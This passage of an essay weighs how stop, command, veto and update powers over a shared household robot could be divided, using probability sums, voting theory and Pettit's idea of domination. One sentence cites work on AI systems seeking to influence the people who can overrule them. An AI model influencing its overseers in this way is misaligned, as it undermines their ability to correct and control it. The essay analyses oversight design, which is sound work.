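Musk's proposal is harder to apply to police robots, because anyone they tried to arrest could stop them with three words. Police forces and armies would therefore ask Tesla to leave the chip out of their robots. As with the central receiver, the exemption would cover the robots best suited to a coup. A government that accepted the coup argument would do better to keep humanoids out of arrests and crowd control than to grant the exemption.

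Even without an exemption, Tesla could build robots that lacked the chip or had a disconnected microphone, and nobody could tell by looking. Outside inspectors would have to take robots from the production line at random, load them with deliberately corrupted software, and check whether they still responded to a shout.

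## A robot shared by forty households: how many people should hold each power

Elon Musk's spoken stop command would let anyone near an Optimus halt it, while Tesla alone would decide on updates. A group that buys its own robot can choose how many people hold each power, anywhere between those two extremes.

In this invented case, forty households in one block of flats own a robot together. It has two arms, and its wheeled base keeps it upright when somebody stops it. It carries shopping upstairs, takes out rubbish and cleans the corridors. One adult from each household takes part in decisions, and a paid building manager runs the robot from day to day. The maker writes the software updates, but the robot installs one only after enough of the building's keyholders approve it.

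### One press or two

Suppose each of the 40 residents stops the robot needlessly on 1% of days, by mistake or as a joke. If they act independently, the chance that at least k of n people do so on the same day is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

Here q is each person's chance of pressing the button, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. If one press is enough, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 40 residents and q = 0.01, somebody stops the robot needlessly on 33% of days. If stopping it took two people, the figure would be 6%, and in practice lower, because both would have to press at about the same time.

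A two-person rule also prevents some necessary stops. Suppose three residents see the robot pushing a heavy trolley towards a child, and each independently has a 60% chance of pressing the stop button. The chance that the robot stops is 94% if one press is enough, but 65% if two are required.

One press is the better rule if

d × (0.94 − 0.65) × H > (0.33 − 0.06) × c

where d is the chance of a real danger on a given day, H is the harm if nobody stops the robot, and c is the cost of a needless stop. If a danger arises on one day in 1,000, H has to be more than about 930 times c. That sounds like a lot, but a needless stop may waste only five minutes of the robot's work, and 930 times five minutes is about 78 hours. A child's broken arm is clearly worse than losing 78 hours of cleaning and carrying.

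The building's robot has wheels because a two-legged one would fall too often. The forty residents would cause 0.4 needless stops a day on average, and about one stop in 28 failed in simulations of the Unitree G1's stop controller. At that rate, needless stops would make a two-legged robot fall about once every ten weeks.

How much disruption a needless stop causes also depends on who may end it. At Switzerland's national exhibition in 2002, up to eleven wheeled tour guides called RoboX, each weighing 115 kilograms, drove among the visitors. *Robots Meet Humans* (Jensen, Tomatis and colleagues, 2005) describes the prominent emergency button on each robot. Visitors could release the button as well as press it, according to *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term* (Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues), so a prank could be over in seconds. In a block of flats, the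 same arrangement would let an impatient resident undo a stop that a neighbour had made for a good reason. The building's rules could let whoever pressed the button release it, and otherwise require the manager to come and check.

### What people do to robots in public

The 1% rate is a guess, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often the public presses a robot's stop button without cause. Such a count could have been made at the RoboX exhibition, where the robots ran for 13,313 hours and served 686,405 visitors. But Tomatis and colleagues did not treat presses as failures and do not report how many there were.

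They do report 504 occasions on which a robot lost track of its position, mainly because visitors or untrained staff had moved it without first disconnecting its motors. That is about one for every 1,360 visitors. If each resident had the same chance of stopping the robot needlessly on a given day, somebody would do so on 3% of days instead of 33%. But most visitors met a RoboX only once, and residents would pass their robot every day. They might press the button less often as they got bored with it, or more often if they found that it annoyed the neighbours.

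Some people are rough with robots on purpose. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a field experiment in which a robot offered people free gifts, several young adults stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, which nobody did to a human. When the robot asked them to stop, some did, but others laughed and carried on, sometimes until the experimenter stepped in. A recorded plea not to press the button without cause would probably fail with the same people, and might make pressing it more fun.

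Deliberate misuse is also unlikely to be spread evenly over forty residents. Suppose one teenager presses the button on 40% of days and nobody else misuses it. A two-person rule would stop the teenager from doing this alone but not with a friend, and it would weaken the protection of everyone in the building. It would be simpler to record the time and place of every press, so that the manager could work out who was responsible and talk to the family.

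The evidence on whether people step in when they should is more worrying. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put a robot that looked like a delivery robot in three places at the University of Sydney. Hidden researchers drove it up to a leafy puddle and left it there as if stuck. Two lenses on the robot then flipped open, and anyone who looked in saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help. People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. The last column of this table is calculated from the researchers' estimates of foot traffic.

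| Place | People passing per minute | Hours | Times people helped | Passers-by for each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of the campus | 7.3 | 6.5 | 14 | 203 |
| Main path to public transport | 28.2 | 5.5 | 10 | 931 |
| Courtyard | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5 | 210 |

People on the busiest path were by far the least likely to help the robot. Each may have left it to somebody else, or the crowd may have hidden the robot, which was only 60 centimetres high. The rates are rough because the robot was not stuck the whole time and the researchers added a waving flag, and later a beep, during the study.

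Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine did not realise it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone. Five of them thought of it as someone else's property, three felt unqualified to intervene, and one assumed university staff would be called.

People would probably act faster to protect a child than to help a stuck robot, which is not hurting anyone. A visitor or a cleaner could still easily hesitate to press a button on a machine that belongs to forty households, so the button's label should say that anyone may press it.

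### When people copy one another or wait

The formula for stops assumes that each person decides alone, but in Sydney people often didn't. One passer-by changed direction to look into the robot after seeing a group do so. Two groups that met beside the robot went up to it together, although one had been about to leave.

A two-person rule is less useful against false alarms if residents copy one another. Suppose that whenever exactly one resident presses the button needlessly, there is a 50% chance that another joins in. Needless stops under the two-person rule then rise from 6% of days to about 20%. Copying helps when the danger is real, raising the chance that two of the three witnesses press from 65% to 79%, but a single-press button gives a 94% chance of a stop without any copying.

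Waiting for someone else to act does more damage. If all three witnesses do this, each one's chance of pressing the button might fall from 60% to 30%. The chance that the robot is stopped would then be 66% if one press is enough, hardly better than the 60% with one alert person alone, and only 22% if two people must press. Requiring a second person may itself encourage people to wait, so the building should let one press stop the robot.

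### Commands: being overruled and reaching agreement

Giving everyone command power on the same terms would be a mistake, because each command uses robot time that the other households could have had. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, describes a hypothetical town where any resident can order street repairs and all taxpayers share the bill. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a smooth street against a small part of the cost, so the town spends too much on streets.

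The robot would have the same problem. If an hour of its work costs the building 4 dollars, the household that orders it pays only 10 cents. That household would be willing to have a clean balcony cleaned again even if the cleaning was worth only 50 cents to it. Buchanan and Tullock point out that putting one commissioner in charge of repairs would cost the average taxpayer less than letting anybody order them.

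One way to choose how many people must agree to a group decision is to compare the harm a person can expect from decisions that others make against her wishes with the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must. The time and effort rise, very steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few people can demand a lot in return for saying yes. A person who does not yet know which votes she will lose should want the rule that makes the sum of the two as small as possible.

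Buchanan and Tullock draw curves for these costs but put no numbers on them. A simple invented version for the forty households is

total cost = H × (1 − k/40) + T × k/(41 − k)

Here k is the number of households that must agree, H is the harm to a household that the others overrule, and bargaining takes more work as T rises. Once k − 1 households have agreed, 41 − k are left that could supply the last vote. If many are left, the others can ignore a household that asks for special favours. If all forty must agree, only one is left, and it can ask for almost anything. The total of harm and bargaining effort is lowest when k is close to 41 − √(1640 × T/H).

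| Decision (with T = 1) | H | Best k | Total cost at best k | Total cost if 21 must agree | Total cost if all 40 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which corridor to clean first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 40 |
| How to divide the robot's hours | 4 | 21 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 40 |
| Whether to keep video from the corridors | 40 | 35 | 10.8 | 20.1 | 40 |

The manager can therefore decide which corridor comes first, a simple majority can settle the timetable, and keeping video should require the consent of 35 of the 40 households. The exact numbers depend on an invented formula, but the pattern comes from Buchanan and Tullock, who argue that people should want stricter rules for decisions that could take away someone's rights than for ordinary public services.

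They also see nothing special about a majority, and write that 51% does not seem much better than 49%. The formula gives a similar result, with a total cost for the timetable of 2.950 if 21 households must agree and 2.952 if 20 must. Requiring more than half is still useful because it prevents conflicting proposals from both passing. If 20 votes were enough, half the households could vote to use the robot for one task in the morning, and the other half could vote to use it for a different task at the same hours.

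According to the book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. In the formula, cutting T to a quarter raises the best number for the timetable from 21 to 31. Voting by phone may not reduce T that much, because it saves people the trip to a meeting but doesn't stop the last household from holding out.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory assumes that people win some votes and lose others, so it works badly in a block of flats where the same group always loses. Suppose ten households on the upper floors need the robot to carry their shopping, while thirty on the lower floors want it for cleaning. The thirty could outvote the ten every week. A majority rule for the timetable would then be fair only if some hours were exempt from the vote.

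Buchanan and Tullock note that charging for a service can replace a stricter voting rule. If each household paid the full 4 dollars an hour, few would order pointless cleaning, and there would be less to vote about. Poorer households might then go without, so the building could first give every household the same number of free hours a month. Unlike the tokens in a token vote, these hours should not be for sale, or the richest residents could buy up the robot's time.

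### Vetoes, and a robot that stays in the cupboard

When too many owners can each keep the others from using something, it tends to go unused. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) gives the example of storefronts that stood empty in Moscow after communism.

A general veto could leave the robot just as idle. Suppose each household has a 1% chance of objecting to any given errand, and one objection is enough to cancel it. The chance that the errand goes ahead is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If each household's chance of objecting is 5%, that falls to 13%. The arithmetic is the same as for needless stops, but a veto is worse because it prevents the shopping from being carried up at all, while a stop delays it by a few minutes.

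The mistake would also be hard to correct later. Heller writes that gathering scattered rights back into a usable bundle can be "brutal and slow". A household with a veto might want payment for giving it up, and the building would have to reach an agreement with all forty. He recommends that policymakers consider what property rights contain, not only how clear they are. A clause that let any household veto any errand would be perfectly clear, but it would leave the robot idle most of the time.

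On the other side, Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that AI systems in general have less to gain from influencing the people who can overrule them if many people hold that veto.

Fewer errands would be blocked if each household could veto only what happens to that household. A family could keep the robot out of its flat, or forbid it to lift a disabled relative. Usually only one household, rather than all forty, could then veto a given errand. Even if every household objected 5% of the time, about 95% of errands would go ahead.

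### Five keys for updates

Most residents can't judge updates, and a bad one could affect everything the robot does, so the building appoints five keyholders to approve updates with digital keys. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance per year of losing control of the key to an attacker, through theft, bribery or a trick, and is reachable 90% of the time. If the five keys are independent, the formula for stops gives the following results.

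| Keys needed to install an update | Attackers can install a bad update | Attackers can block a good update | Enough keyholders are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 59.0% |

Requiring all five keys protects very well against a malicious update, but it lets an attacker with one key block an urgent security fix by refusing to approve it. Even without an attack, the keyholders would often be unable to act. If installing an update takes k of n keys, blocking it takes n − k + 1. Three of five is the only rule in the table that makes installing a malicious update and blocking a fix equally hard.

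People also lose keys by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study encryption, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees. All three were needed to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. As Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts, one trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his share. The association had to annul the election and required only two of the three trustees for the new one.

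If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, a rule that requires all three keys fails 14% of the time and a rule that requires two fails 0.7% of the time. But requiring only two lets two colluding trustees act without the third. That risk seems worth taking for a residents' committee, since its members would probably lose keys more often than cryptographers do.

The figure of 0.12% for three of five keys is too optimistic, because the keys are unlikely to be independent. All five keyholders might use the same phone app. If there is a chance f that a flaw in the app exposes every key at once, the real risk is

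P = f + (1 − f) × P₃

where P₃ is the 0.12% from the table. With f at only 1%, the risk is 1.1%, almost ten times as high. More keyholders would hardly help. With nine of them and five keys needed, the risk would be 0.003% without the common flaw and 1.0% with it. The building would gain more by using two different apps, or by giving some of the keyholders separate hardware keys.

If none of the five keyholders understands updates and they all follow the manager's advice, the manager effectively decides alone. At least one keyholder should therefore be a technician who works for neither the manager nor the maker. The keyholders should also avoid going on holiday in the same fortnight, because the 99.1% figure depends on their being away at different times.

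### The manager who does whatever residents ask

Suppose the building's manager holds every power. She is competent and kind, and in ten years she has never refused a reasonable request. This might be a good arrangement, judged by the likelihood of errors and attacks.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. He compares a person's options to doors. Even if every door is open, a person whose doorkeeper can shut any of them at will gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it. His 1997 book *Republicanism* defined this kind of domination as a power to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*).

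Suppose a woman on the fifth floor can't manage the stairs and depends on the robot for her food. The manager has always sent it, but if she wants to complain about how the manager spends the building's money, she has to wonder whether her shopping will start to arrive late. By Pettit's test, free people can look one another in the eye without an imbalance of power giving them good reason for fear or deference. The woman can't look at the manager that way, even though the manager has done nothing wrong. The same objection applies on a larger scale when a single chief executive decides what a million robots will do.

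This does not mean that all forty residents need command power. For Pettit, people are dominated to the extent that somebody can interfere with them at little penalty or risk to herself, so the building can protect residents by giving the manager more to lose if she interferes. It could require her to publish the timetable and give a written reason for every refusal. It could also let a panel of three residents overturn a refusal the same day, and let a majority of households dismiss her. She would still run the robot, and most residents would never need to use these checks.

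A majority of 21 households could neglect the woman on the fifth floor as easily as one manager could, so giving the manager's powers to a majority would not be enough. Pettit raises the same problem about the state, which needs enough power to protect people from one another and may then dominate them itself. The building could guarantee a daily delivery to each household that can't use the stairs, and require 35 votes to change that guarantee. This would also protect the upper floors if they lost every vote on the timetable.

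Even the stop button is somewhat problematic by Pettit's standard, because if any resident can stop the robot, any of the woman's 39 neighbours could halt it while it is bringing her medicine. They have much less power than the manager, though, because a neighbour has to be standing next to the robot, the robot records the press, and stopping it only delays the delivery. To keep the delay short, the manager or a deputy should have to check a stopped robot within ten minutes whenever it is carrying medicine, and take the medicine upstairs by hand if the robot can't safely go on.
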